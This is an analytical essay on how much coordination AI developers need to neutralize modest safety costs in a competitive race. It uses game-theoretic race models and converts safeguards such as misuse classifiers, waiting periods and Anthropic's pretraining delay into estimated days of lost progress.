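# How much coordination is needed to neutralize modest safety costs in AI races

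## Why a small safety cost can matter in a race

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, have limited computing power, or compute. They split it between training stronger models, serving customers and safety research, so using more for one leaves less for the others. Suppose one developer, A, is considering a safeguard that would take 5 percent of its compute, such as a system that monitors its AI agents as they work. A can spare the compute, and its managers believe the safeguard would prevent accidents. But A has two equally strong rivals, B and C. If they skip the safeguard and put the same 5 percent into training, A may finish behind them.

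If A drops the safeguard for fear of this, and B and C reason the same way, all three end up without a protection that each wanted. An agreement could prevent that, but it is less obvious how much agreement and enforcement are needed. One anonymous respondent in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, believed that easy steps by industry could make the race less intense and that this "only requires a little bit of coordination". That view is plausible for small safety costs, and we can test it with arithmetic.

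### The safety cost and two responses to it

A safety cost is the compute, time, performance or revenue a developer gives up by adopting a safety measure. Writers on AI safety more often call it an alignment tax or safety tax, alignment being the effort to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend. In a 2019 talk quoted in Wiktionary's entry for *alignment tax*, the computer scientist Paul Christiano described it as "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". He credited the idea to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky.

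"Tax" is a slightly misleading word, since much of the cost is developer time, extra compute or weaker performance, as the discussion forum LessWrong points out in its entry on the term. The entry also describes two extremes. With no tax, an aligned system performs as well as an unaligned one, so nobody has a reason to build the unaligned one. With the maximum tax, alignment makes a system useless, so the only choice is between an unaligned system and none. A's safeguard is close to the zero end, which can make it seem as if the problem will solve itself.

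Christiano distinguished between finding methods that reduce the cost of safety and finding ways to get developers to accept it. For the second, EA Forum's *alignment tax* lists persuading individual developers and arranging coordination so that a group accepts the cost together. Persuasion alone may fail even when a developer cares about safety, as in the case of A, whose managers already want the safeguard. Reducing the cost helps because a safeguard that takes 5 percent of compute instead of 20 leaves less need for coordination. But as long as some cost remains, a developer in a close race may gain by skipping the safeguard.

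### The race to the bottom

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes how such a race unfolds. One company cuts its spending on safety to develop faster. This improves its expected place in the race and worsens its rivals' places, which gives them a reason to cut too. Once every company has cut, their places are roughly what they would have been if none had, but their systems are more dangerous.

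For a small safety cost to matter in a race, being early must bring a substantial reward. Askell and colleagues conceded that this reward may be weak, because a late entrant can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. They also asked why drug companies, which also gain from speed, do not race to the bottom on safety. Their most plausible explanation was that regulation, liability and customers make an unsafe drug expensive for its seller. These forces are weaker in AI. Customers can hardly judge how safe a complex model is, and much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it.

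OpenAI says in its charter that it is concerned about late-stage development becoming "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) cites this line in its case for joint safety research. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is more hopeful about competition. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that responsible practices attract recruits, and that rival companies adopt a practice once they hear that they lost candidates over it. He calls this a race to the top. His evidence is his own experience of hiring, and he grants in the same passage that the commercial race to the bottom is "very real". If he is right about recruits, easier hiring offsets part of a developer's safety cost, so the pressure to skip safety measures is smaller than the cost alone would suggest.

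### Prisoner's dilemma or assurance game

Whether A should adopt the safeguard depends on what its rivals do and on who suffers when a developer skips the safeguard. Suppose, for illustration, that the prize, meaning everything that leadership in AI is worth to a company, is 300 units, so three evenly matched developers each expect 100. A's expected prize falls to 97 if it alone adopts the safeguard and rises to 103 if it alone skips it. (These numbers are roughly right if the chance of winning is proportional to compute.) Running the safeguard costs a further 1 unit, whatever the rivals do.

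Skipping also harms all three developers through accidents and lost public trust. In the left half of the table, each developer that skips does 2 units of damage to every developer. In the right half, one developer skipping is enough to do the full 6 units of damage to each. The entries are A's results. To keep the table small, B and C always make the same choice.

| | Damage adds up: B and C pay | Damage adds up: B and C skip | One is enough: B and C pay | One is enough: B and C skip |
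|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pays | 99 | 92 | 99 | 90 |
| A skips | 101 | 94 | 97 | 94 |

Where the damage adds up, A does better by skipping the safety work whatever B and C choose. If they do the work, A gets 101 by skipping and 99 by doing it. If they skip, A gets 94 by skipping and 92 by doing it. B and C face the same choice, so all three skip and get 94, although each would get 99 if they all did the work. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Trust does not solve it, because A gains 2 units by skipping even when it is certain that the others will do the work.

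Where one careless developer is enough, A should do whatever its rivals do. Paying is best if they pay (99 against 97), and skipping is best if they skip (94 against 90). This is an assurance game, also called a stag hunt or trust dilemma. Everyone may pay or everyone may skip, and either outcome is stable once everyone expects it. Askell and colleagues assume that a company cooperates when cooperation has the higher expected value given its beliefs about the other side. On these numbers, A pays if it thinks the chance that B and C will both pay is above two-thirds. Credible information about its rivals' plans could therefore be enough to get A to pay, without any penalty for skipping.

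Researchers disagree about which game describes AI. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) sets out the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best move is to race, and then rejects it, partly by arguing that advocates overrate the gains from winning. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race between states to build superintelligence is a trust dilemma, because the race itself creates a risk of war and of losing control of the technology. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) found that the outcome for two firms choosing how fast to develop depends on the risk of disaster. At low risk, racing is the only equilibrium, meaning the only pattern from which neither firm gains by departing alone. At intermediate risk, both racing and restraint are equilibria, and at high risk only restraint is.

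All three works are about the danger of the race as a whole. The optimists' argument is weaker for a single 5 percent safeguard, because skipping it may add only slightly to the shared danger, in which case fear of disaster does little to deter a developer. But the developer also has little to gain by skipping it. It is safer to plan for a prisoner's dilemma than to count on an assurance game.

Both versions of the table show a single decision, but real developers face each other repeatedly. Repetition usually helps, because a company that skips safety work can expect its rivals to retaliate later. However, Askell and colleagues noted that if AI progress is very rapid, the race may come to resemble a single round, an exception that has become more pressing since 2019.

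### What cancels out when everyone pays

A developer's competitive loss is the fall in its expected prize when it bears the safety cost and its rivals do not. For A, that loss is 3 units. B and C gain 1.5 units each because some of A's chance of winning has moved to them, so the total expected prize is unchanged. If all three adopt the safeguard, each expects 100 again and the competitive loss is gone. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models competing labs with the same property. Each lab's odds depend only on differences in arrival dates, so they don't change if all the labs arrive a month earlier.

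The remaining 1 unit is the real cost, which remains even when every developer adopts the safeguard and no one's position changes. The chips that run the safeguard cannot serve customers at the same time. Only more efficient methods can reduce this part of the cost, so coordination does not affect it. A developer deciding alone therefore faces a cost of 4 units for a safeguard that would cost it 1 unit if all three adopted it.

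The cancellation is complete only if everyone in the race takes on a proportional handicap. A developer outside the agreement keeps its advantage over all the members, and a measure with a fixed price burdens a small company more than a large one. The competitive loss also depends on the decisiveness of the race, meaning how much a small lead in capability raises the chance of winning. If the leader takes nearly everything, A could lose far more than 3 units from a 5 percent handicap. Formal race models can be used to estimate this loss.

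Neutralizing a safety cost means ensuring that no covered developer gains by skipping the safety measure. In the prisoner's dilemma above, A saves 4 units by skipping but bears 2 units of the damage this causes, so a guaranteed penalty of slightly more than 2 units would be enough. Developers would still bear the real cost of the measure, and any danger it does not address would remain.

### How close the developers are

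In late 2026 the leading American developers are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, formerly xAI. Meta also builds frontier models, and Chinese developers are some distance behind. Amodei wrote in the November essay that US frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (reproduced in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). His own company is in the race, but his estimate gives a usable scale for these gaps.

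A safety cost is modest if it is small compared with the usual gap between rivals. A few percent of compute or a few weeks of delay would count, as does A's safeguard. Anthropic's decision to delay its next model's pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) by at least six weeks is a borderline case, since six weeks is half of a three-month lead and Amodei called the delay "very substantial". Even a modest cost can change the order of developers who are nearly level, which is why Askell and colleagues expected cooperation to be harder when the frontrunners are close.

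### Sharing an overhead and slowing down

Much of the public argument in 2026 has been about pacing AI development, a larger step than adopting a shared safeguard. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatories wrote that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies within hours.

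On September 12, Amodei (2026) called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for developers to improve their models' capabilities more slowly while continuing to train and make technical progress. Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis endorsed the idea within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, was among those who objected that a slowdown lets adversaries catch up. He dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government.

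A shared overhead and a general slowdown require different agreements. If developers A, B and C each give 5 percent of their compute to a safeguard, the frontier moves at nearly its old speed and an outsider gains little on them. In a deliberate slowdown, members give up months or years of revenue and progress, and any capable developer outside the agreement gains that time. Amodei accepted that democratic countries can slow down only by as much as their companies lead those of authoritarian states. He also expected some forms of coordination to need government support for legal reasons, including antitrust rules on agreements between competitors.

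Gan's model follows three labs through a "takeoff", from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. It assumes a 75 percent chance of catastrophe if the labs race. Raising every lab's safety share from 5 to 25 percent of compute, far more than a modest safety cost, lowers that chance to 53.6 percent. The labs offset part of the benefit by racing faster. A common rule on how much compute goes to capability research lowers the chance to about 6 percent, but it lengthens the takeoff from 18 months to 69 and cuts that research from half of all compute to 0.06 percent. The inputs describe a scenario, so the exact percentages matter little, but the common rule still requires a far larger sacrifice than the higher safety share.

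Even a delay that hurts one company may barely slow the technology. Lifland (2026), writing for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimated in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic's six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, because other research continues in the meantime. He thought the model behind this estimate slightly understated the effect. In Lifland's view, making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement that includes China. An agreement on A's safeguard can be much less demanding, but it reduces risk only as much as the safeguard does.

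## Measuring the safety cost

Developer A's safeguard uses 5 percent of its compute, while Anthropic postpones a training run by six weeks. To tell which safety cost is larger, we need a common unit. Days of delay work well because people usually state the gaps between developers in months.

### Three kinds of cost

In 2022 Jan Leike, who then led safety research at OpenAI, divided the alignment tax into three kinds. A performance cost makes the finished model worse at something useful. A development cost is the resources that go into a safety measure, such as researchers' time, compute and payments to people who rate the model's answers. A time-to-deployment cost is the time it takes to make a trained model safe enough to release.

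The last of these is already measured in days. For performance, Leike suggested measuring how much extra compute the safer model needs to regain its old score when it answers users. If it has to write two answers every time and keep the better one, the tax is 100 percent. This expresses a loss of quality as compute, which we can then convert into time.

Leike's own figures, now dated, are for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions. He guessed that it cost 5 to 20 percent as much to develop as GPT-3, the model it was built on. Most of that work would have been the same for a model ten times larger or smaller. The wait before deployment fell from about nine months to three once OpenAI could reuse its data and code. He warned against expecting the wait to keep falling, because the existing techniques would stop working on sufficiently capable models.

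### From compute to days

Suppose a developer's compute doubles every d months, and a safety measure takes a share c of it. The developer has 1 − c of its compute left, and growth makes up the difference after a delay of

d × log₂(1/(1 − c)) months.

The logarithm is the number of doublings needed to recover the lost compute. A measure that took half of A's compute would set A back one doubling, or d months. With d = 6, losing 5 percent sets A back 0.44 months, or about 13 days, and losing 25 percent would set it back about 2.5 months. A gives up 5 percent every year, but the lag stays at 13 days because A's compute grows as fast as its rivals'.

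Six months is a reasonable value for d. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an analysis by Josh You for the research group Epoch AI, found that Anthropic's spending doubles every six months. OpenAI's spending triples each year, so it doubles about every seven and a half months. Both figures are in dollars, so if a dollar buys more computing each year, compute doubles faster than spending. Epoch AI (2026) also estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has doubled every 5.2 months since 2020, while the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter doubles every nine months. For doubling times between 5.2 and nine months, the safeguard delays A by 12 to 20 days.

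Which compute the safeguard displaces matters more. The 13-day estimate holds if A trims all its activities equally. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that AI companies publish audited breakdowns of their compute, and gives a hypothetical example in which 64 percent goes to capabilities research and development (R&D) and 19 percent to serving customers. If A divided its compute that way and took the whole 5 percent from capabilities R&D, it would lose nearly 8 percent of its R&D compute and be delayed by about 21 days.

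The formula also gives sensible results for much larger cuts. Larsen and Dean estimated that capping capabilities R&D at 15 percent of compute from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", a period of very rapid AI-driven progress, by about a year. The formula gives 12.6 months for a cut from 64 percent to 15 percent, which is a little over two halvings, though the close match may be partly luck.

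### Whether capability follows compute

All of this assumes that capability follows compute, so that a developer with the compute its rival had 13 days ago also has the capabilities its rival had then. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gives this assumption some theoretical support. It models the time horizon of AI systems, meaning the length of the tasks they can complete. Time horizon depends on compute and algorithms, and finding better algorithms takes experiments, which also use compute. In this model, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon. The paper acknowledges that its assumption about algorithms is contestable, since it rules out explosive progress driven by software alone.

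Compute matters less if researchers' work is a separate input. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45. Under this formula, cutting R&D compute by 5 percent slows software progress by only 2.3 percent. At an otherwise steady pace, A would lose about 8 days in a year, plus whatever it lost from smaller training runs. Unlike the fixed lag of 13 days, this loss would grow by another 8 days in the second year. Both approaches put A's delay over a year or two at one to a few weeks.

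### What safeguards cost in practice

Misuse classifiers are programs that screen a model's conversations and block dangerous ones, such as requests for help with biological weapons. They are a useful test case because Anthropic has published measurements of two generations of them. The first generation, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), added 23.7 percent to the compute needed to run the model. It also caused the model to refuse an extra 0.38 percent of conversations in a sample of 5,000, or about 19.

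A year later, the added compute was far lower. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the new system adds about 1 percent to the compute used on Claude Opus 4.0 traffic. Much of the reduction comes from screening in two stages. A probe that needs little compute reads internal activity the model already produces, and only suspicious exchanges go on to a classifier that needs more. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (*Constitutional Classifiers++*, 2026) tested the system on a month of real traffic to a newer model, and the probe sent about 5.5 percent of it to the second stage. The new system refused 0.05 percent of queries. It also had about a quarter as many serious vulnerabilities per attempted attack as the old one.

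That paper's authors all work at Anthropic. The size of the improvement they report depends on the baseline. Anthropic reports an 87 percent drop in refusals from the original rate of 0.38 percent. But when Cunningham and colleagues compared their systems on production traffic, the previous generation refused only 0.073 percent of queries, which makes the drop about a third. The paper's headline 40-fold saving is relative to an intermediate design that cost half as much again as the first generation. Relative to the first generation, the saving is about 29-fold. The new classifiers have a low cost on any of these comparisons, but for a costlier safeguard, a favorable baseline could hide a significant cost.

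These percentages apply only to the compute that serves customers. If that is 19 percent of the total, as in Larsen and Dean's example, the first-generation classifiers used about 4.5 percent of all compute. If that loss is spread evenly across the company, it causes a delay of 12 days, close to the delay from A's safeguard. The new classifiers cause a delay of about half a day.

False refusals reduce revenue. At a rate of 0.05 percent, the system wrongly refuses at most one query in 2,000, so the direct loss of sales is tiny. The loss could be larger if the refusals mainly affect chemists and biologists, who may take all their business to a rival after being refused a few times.

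Evaluators' fees and the cost of complying with safety laws are measured in dollars, so we can compare them with a developer's compute budget. Anthropic's budget, by You's estimate, is nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion a year. Suppose an outside evaluation, or a year's compliance with a safety law, costs $10 million (an invented figure, to show the method). That is 0.025 percent of the annual budget, which the formula converts to less than two hours of delay. For a developer with a hundredth of Anthropic's budget, the same bill would mean a delay of more than six days.

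The delay caused by an evaluation can easily matter more than its fee, and it should be measured by how many days it postpones the release. If an evaluation takes two weeks and the developer cannot release its model until the results arrive, the delay is 14 days. If the evaluators can start on an earlier version while engineers finish the product, the delay is shorter, because much of the evaluation overlaps with work the developer had to do anyway.

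### Calendar delay and capability delay

Two reasonable measurements of Anthropic's pretraining delay differ by a factor of at least 14. The company moved the start of the run from November to January. Amodei's main reasons were to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei said no security incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic would wait longer if necessary.

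This is a delay of at least 42 calendar days. Under the formula, a developer would lose as much time by giving up about 15 percent of its compute. But Lifland's median estimate of two to three days is equivalent to giving up only about 1 percent.

The two numbers differ because research continues while the run waits. When pretraining starts in January, it can use whatever researchers have learned since November, so the resulting model may be better than the one it replaces. The chips can also do other work in the meantime. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would use the time for their later training, as part of its normal cycle. If so, the delay barely set Anthropic back. Another commenter replied that using such a public statement as cover would probably provoke a whistleblower.

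Which number to use depends on what the developers are competing for. If they are competing to sell the next model, the calendar figure is closer, because customers may get that model up to six weeks late. If they are racing to automate AI research first, the loss is probably nearer to Lifland's estimate. However, his estimate is about when dangerous capabilities arrive, which is not quite the same as how far Anthropic falls behind OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

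A short wait can delay progress more than a long pause if it applies to every model. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day waiting period during which it will not use a new frontier model for research on making future models more capable. Lifland estimated that if developers kept to such a period throughout takeoff, AI that fully automates AI research at the level of the best humans would arrive about two weeks later, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends for legislation would delay these milestones by about two months and 3.5 to 5 months, respectively. That estimate generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement. All these delays are medians with wide uncertainty.

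Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's takeoff model to estimate the effect on a different milestone, superintelligence. In the model, a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 37 days, and a 60-day wait delays it by 126 days. Both delays are longer than the wait, presumably because each delayed model also slows work on its successor. The delays are still fairly short because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

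A delay of a given length also forgoes more progress than it used to. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, cite an estimate by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate. At that pace, a six-week full stop would forgo as much progress as a 12-week stop once did. METR would not be surprised by any rate from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one, so the equivalent could be 8 to 18 weeks. A delay estimate made a few years ago may therefore understate the capability that a developer gives up today.

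### Common errors

Counting only direct spending makes safety look too cheap. Anthropic's plans include moving more than 100 technical employees from the teams that advance its models to work that includes alignment, as Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reported. Their salaries cost the company the same as before, but it loses the work they would have done on new capabilities. In Tadepalli's formula, losing 5 percent of research labor slows software progress by 2.8 percent, slightly more than losing 5 percent of R&D compute does. (Labor in that formula includes AI agents, so 100 people may be a small share of the total.)

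The opposite error is to overstate the safety cost by ignoring how a measure benefits the developer. Leike noted that alignment training sometimes raises a model's scores on several benchmarks, which makes the performance cost negative. Better security for model weights protects a developer's lead as well as the public, because a rival that stole the weights would catch up at once. Some of the six weeks may therefore be an investment that Anthropic would have made anyway for commercial reasons. To find the safety cost, we should count only what the developer would save overall by dropping the measure, after subtracting these benefits.

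Developers' own figures are hard to avoid, since few outsiders can see how a company uses its chips and staff. A company that wants credit for its sacrifices or is resisting a new rule has a reason to overstate its safety costs, while one that is promoting its own safeguard has a reason to understate that safeguard's cost. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission, but Amodei has an interest in that account, and the phrase is too vague to convert into days. Audited breakdowns of the kind that Larsen and Dean propose would make such statements much easier to check.

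### Negligible, modest and large costs

If the usual gap between leading American developers is about 90 days, we can call a cost of up to three days negligible, one of up to about 30 days modest, and a longer one large. These limits are judgment calls, and they should be lower for developers only two or three weeks apart. In the table, d is six months and each measure draws evenly on all of a developer's compute. The classifier rows use Larsen and Dean's example, in which 19 percent of compute goes to serving customers.

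| Measure | What it takes | Approximate delay | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation or compliance bill (invented figure) | $10 million from a $40 billion budget | Under 2 hours | Negligible |
| Misuse classifiers, 2026 | About 1% of serving compute | Half a day | Negligible |
| Misuse classifiers, 2025 | 23.7% of serving compute | 12 days | Modest |
| A's safeguard | 5% of all compute | 13 days | Modest |
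| Evaluation that holds up a release (invented figure) | Two weeks | Up to 14 days | Modest |
| 14-day waiting period throughout takeoff | Delayed use of each new model in research | 2 to 4 weeks; 37 days for superintelligence | Modest, bordering on large |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | At least six weeks before one training run | 2 to 3 days of capability; at least 42 calendar days | Negligible or large, depending on the prize |
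| A safeguard five times as costly as A's | 25% of all compute | 2.5 months | Large |
| 60 to 90 day waiting period | Delayed use of each new model in research | 2 to 5 months | Large |
| Cap on capabilities R&D | All but 15% of compute goes to other uses | About a year | Large |

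## Working out what a developer loses by paying alone

How much a 13-day delay hurts developer A depends on how much a small lead matters for winning the prize. A loses almost nothing if customers and investors barely notice two weeks, but the delay could be ruinous if the first developer to reach some milestone takes the whole market. Economists describe this with a contest formula, which turns differences in ability or effort into chances of winning.

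### The contest formula

The running example is illustrative, and its numbers do not describe any real company. As before, A, B and C are equally capable, and the prize is worth V. If the letters also stand for their capabilities, A's chance of winning is

A^m / (A^m + B^m + C^m).

The exponent m, the decisiveness of the race, sets how much a developer's chance of winning depends on its capability. At m = 0, capability makes no difference and every developer has the same chance. At m = 1, a developer with twice a rival's capability has twice the rival's chance of winning. As m grows, the most capable developer becomes almost certain to win.

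Adopting the safety measure multiplies a developer's capability by 0.95, assuming capability is proportional to compute. If only A adopts it, A's chance of winning is therefore 0.95^m / (0.95^m + 2). The table also shows A's chance if B and C adopt the measure and A doesn't. To illustrate m, the second column shows the head start that would double A's odds against a rival if capability doubles every six months.

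| m | Head start that doubles the odds | A's chance if it pays alone | Loss from 33.3% | A's chance if it alone skips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 months | 32.2% | 1.1 points | 34.5% |
| 5 | 5 weeks | 27.9% | 5.4 points | 39.3% |
| 20 | 9 days | 15.2% | 18.1 points | 58.2% |

With a prize of 300 units, A's competitive loss is 3.4 units at m = 1 (rounded to 3 in the earlier example), 16 units at m = 5 and 54 units at m = 20. Running the safeguard still costs only 1 unit.

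If all three developers accept the safety cost, every term in the formula contains the factor 0.95^m, which cancels. The competitive loss is therefore zero at any m, even in a very decisive race.

### An approximation, and where it fails

For a small safety cost there is a shortcut. Suppose n equal developers compete and one of them gives up a share c of its capability. The top of the fraction shrinks by a proportion of about m × c. The bottom shrinks too, but only by 1/n as much, because the payer is one developer among n. Its chance therefore falls by a proportion of m × c × (1 − 1/n). Since that chance was 1/n to begin with, the loss is about

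m × c × (1/n)(1 − 1/n).

For A at m = 1 this gives 0.05 × 1/3 × 2/3, or 1.1 percentage points, which matches the table. The shortcut overstates the loss by about 2 percent at m = 5 and by 23 percent at m = 20 (22.2 points instead of 18.1). At m = 50 it gives a loss of 56 points, although A has only 33 to lose. The error grows because the shortcut subtracts the same amount for each increase in the handicap, whereas a developer that has already lost most of its chance of winning has little left to lose. The shortcut is safe to use while m × c is below about one half.

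The shortcut also shows that m matters more than the number of rivals. At m = 1, A loses 2.5 percent of its expected prize against one rival, 3.3 percent against two and 4.5 percent against nine. Extra rivals can at most double the proportional loss A would suffer in a two-way race, while raising m from 1 to 20 multiplies A's loss by 16.

A lead reduces what a developer loses by adopting safety measures alone, but only in a decisive race. Suppose A is three months ahead of both rivals. At m = 20, adopting the measures alone lowers its chance of winning only from 99.8 to 99.5 percent. At m = 5, its chance falls from 73.9 to 68.6 percent, about the same loss as when all three are level. So a high m puts severe pressure on developers who are level, but very little on a clear leader.

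### When the strongest always wins

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman 2013; journal version 2016) analyzes the extreme case in which the top performer wins for certain. Much of the later work builds on its model. Each team has a capability between 0 and a maximum μ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s. Otherwise it causes a disaster that leaves every team with nothing.

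A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds and 1 − e if a rival's does, where e is the teams' enmity. At e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, and at e = 0 a team does not care who wins. The disaster could be the end of the world, but Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) pointed out in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* that the model also fits a lesser accident that hurts all firms equally, for instance by leading to a complete ban on the technology.

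Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead of the second team by a gap Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Its expected payoff would be about s − Δ, compared with (1 − e)s if it accepts defeat, so overtaking is worthwhile only if s is above Δ/e. In equilibrium the leader therefore chooses safety Δ/e, or full safety if the gap is larger than e. With e = 1 and a gap of 0.3, the leader runs a 70 percent risk of disaster. If the top two teams are level, the winner takes no precautions.

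Armstrong and colleagues compared this case with two others, one in which teams know only their own capability and one in which they know no team's capability, not even their own. Their formulas give the following risks of disaster when e = 1 and μ = 2 (capabilities vary over a range twice as large as the cost of full safety).

| Teams | Nobody's capability known | Only own capability known | All capabilities known |
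|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams make the race more dangerous here, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

In this model, the risk is much lower when safety costs are small. If capabilities range from 0 to 20, so that full safety sets a team back by only 5 percent of the range, the risk for three teams is 7 percent when all capabilities are known and about 0.1 percent when each team knows only its own. The top two teams are usually so far apart that cutting safety would not change the winner. But this result depends on capabilities varying widely and independently. Amodei estimates that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, which would make the field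 narrower and close finishes common.

### What developers know about their rivals

In the table, risk rises as teams know more about capabilities, which would be a problem for anyone hoping to coordinate through openness. But Armstrong and colleagues found that when enmity and the importance of capability are both low, a race can be safer if capabilities are public than if each team knows only its own.

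Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found a more general result by adding a decisiveness parameter to the same model, so that the state with the lower score sometimes wins. They studied two states racing to build a dangerous military technology, and more decisive races were usually more dangerous. When capabilities are public, states that discover a wide gap compete less, while states that discover they are close cut safety to win. The second effect is larger only when decisiveness is high. In the case they plotted, openness about capabilities makes the race safer as long as decisiveness is below 6. On their scale, which differs from the running example's, a value of 6 means that abandoning all safety multiplies a state's odds of winning by about 400.

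In both models each side chooses its safety level once. Real developers can also use information about their rivals to respond to what they do. Fudenberg and Koh let two firms adjust their speed continuously, and then assumed that a firm's progress stays hidden until it deploys its models. The longer the delay before deployment, the larger the lead a firm can build before its rival reacts, and the harder it is to sustain restraint. For a single safeguard, developers mainly need to know whether their rivals are running it. They can find this out without learning how strong the rivals' unreleased models are, which avoids much of the danger that Armstrong and colleagues described.

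An experiment suggests that people respond strongly to what a rival does. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of participants choose repeatedly between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Each unsafe choice also raised the player's risk of a setback if they won or tied. Contrary to the preregistered hypothesis, raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 percent made no significant difference to behavior. In later, unplanned analyses of 338 participants, the most reliable predictor of an unsafe choice was that the opponent had just made one. Participants who fell behind also tended to take more risks, though this result was less robust. The participants were not running companies, but the findings fit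 the idea that visible restraint by rivals makes restraint easier.

### Gan's model of a shared hazard

Gan assumes that any lab can cause a disaster during the takeoff, whereas in the model of Armstrong and colleagues only the winner can. A disaster would wipe out what every lab stands to gain. If none occurs, each lab keeps a business of equal value, and one also wins a commercial prize. Each lab chooses what share of its compute to spend on capability research, and that share determines when it arrives. The chance of winning depends on the arrival dates through a formula much like the one above.

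Gan measures the pressure to race by asking how much an extra month of delay must reduce the total hazard before a lab will accept it. Under a common rule, which sets one research share for all the labs, the answer is the monthly discount rate r, the cost of receiving the same money a month later. Gan sets it at 0.25 percent. For a lab in a race, the answer is

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π,

where N is the number of labs, π is the prize's share of everything at stake, and κ (kappa) measures how strongly an earlier arrival improves the odds. With three labs, π = 0.5 and κ = 0.075, a month of delay must reduce the hazard by about 8.3 percent, 33 times as much as under the common rule.

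Each term reflects a different reason to race. The first, 0.75 percent, is larger than the discount rate because each lab counts only a third of the danger its own speed adds, which Gan calls the hazard externality. The second, 7.5 percent, comes from the contest for the prize. It disappears under a common rule because someone wins the prize whatever speed the labs share.

These inputs are scenario assumptions. Gan took the 18-month takeoff and the 75 percent risk of catastrophe from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, assumed that racing labs spend half their compute on capability research, and then chose the κ that makes this behavior rational. The model therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be if the other assumptions hold, but it cannot show that the contest drives real labs.

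The required strength is surprisingly low. At κ = 0.075, a lab needs a lead of about nine months to double its odds against a rival, so this contest is milder than the running example at m = 1. A lab that cut its research compute by 5 percent would arrive about nine days later, and its chance of winning the prize would fall from 33.3 to 32.9 percent. But a lab that alone adopted the common rule's pace, which stretches the takeoff from 18 months to 69, would arrive about four years after its rivals and have roughly a 1 percent chance of winning.

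### How much of the danger comes from the contest

Gan estimated how much of the extra risk comes from the contest by removing the two reasons to race one at a time. Removing the contest first lowers the risk from 75 to 12 percent, compared with 6 percent under the common rule, so the contest explains 91 percent of the gap. But if labs first count all the danger they create, the risk falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest then closes only the remaining 39 percent of the gap.

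The order matters because the two forces multiply. A lab that ignores two-thirds of the danger it creates gives three times as much weight to every gain from speed, including a better chance of winning the prize. Neither order is more correct, so Gan also reports the average. All three figures are lower if the assumed risk of a full-speed race is 25 percent.

| | Assumed risk 75% | Assumed risk 25% |
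|---|---|---|
| Risk under a common rule | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| Part of the gap that closes if the contest goes first | 91% | 69% |
| Part that closes if the contest goes after the hazard externality | 39% | 20% |
| Average of the two orders | 65% | 44% |

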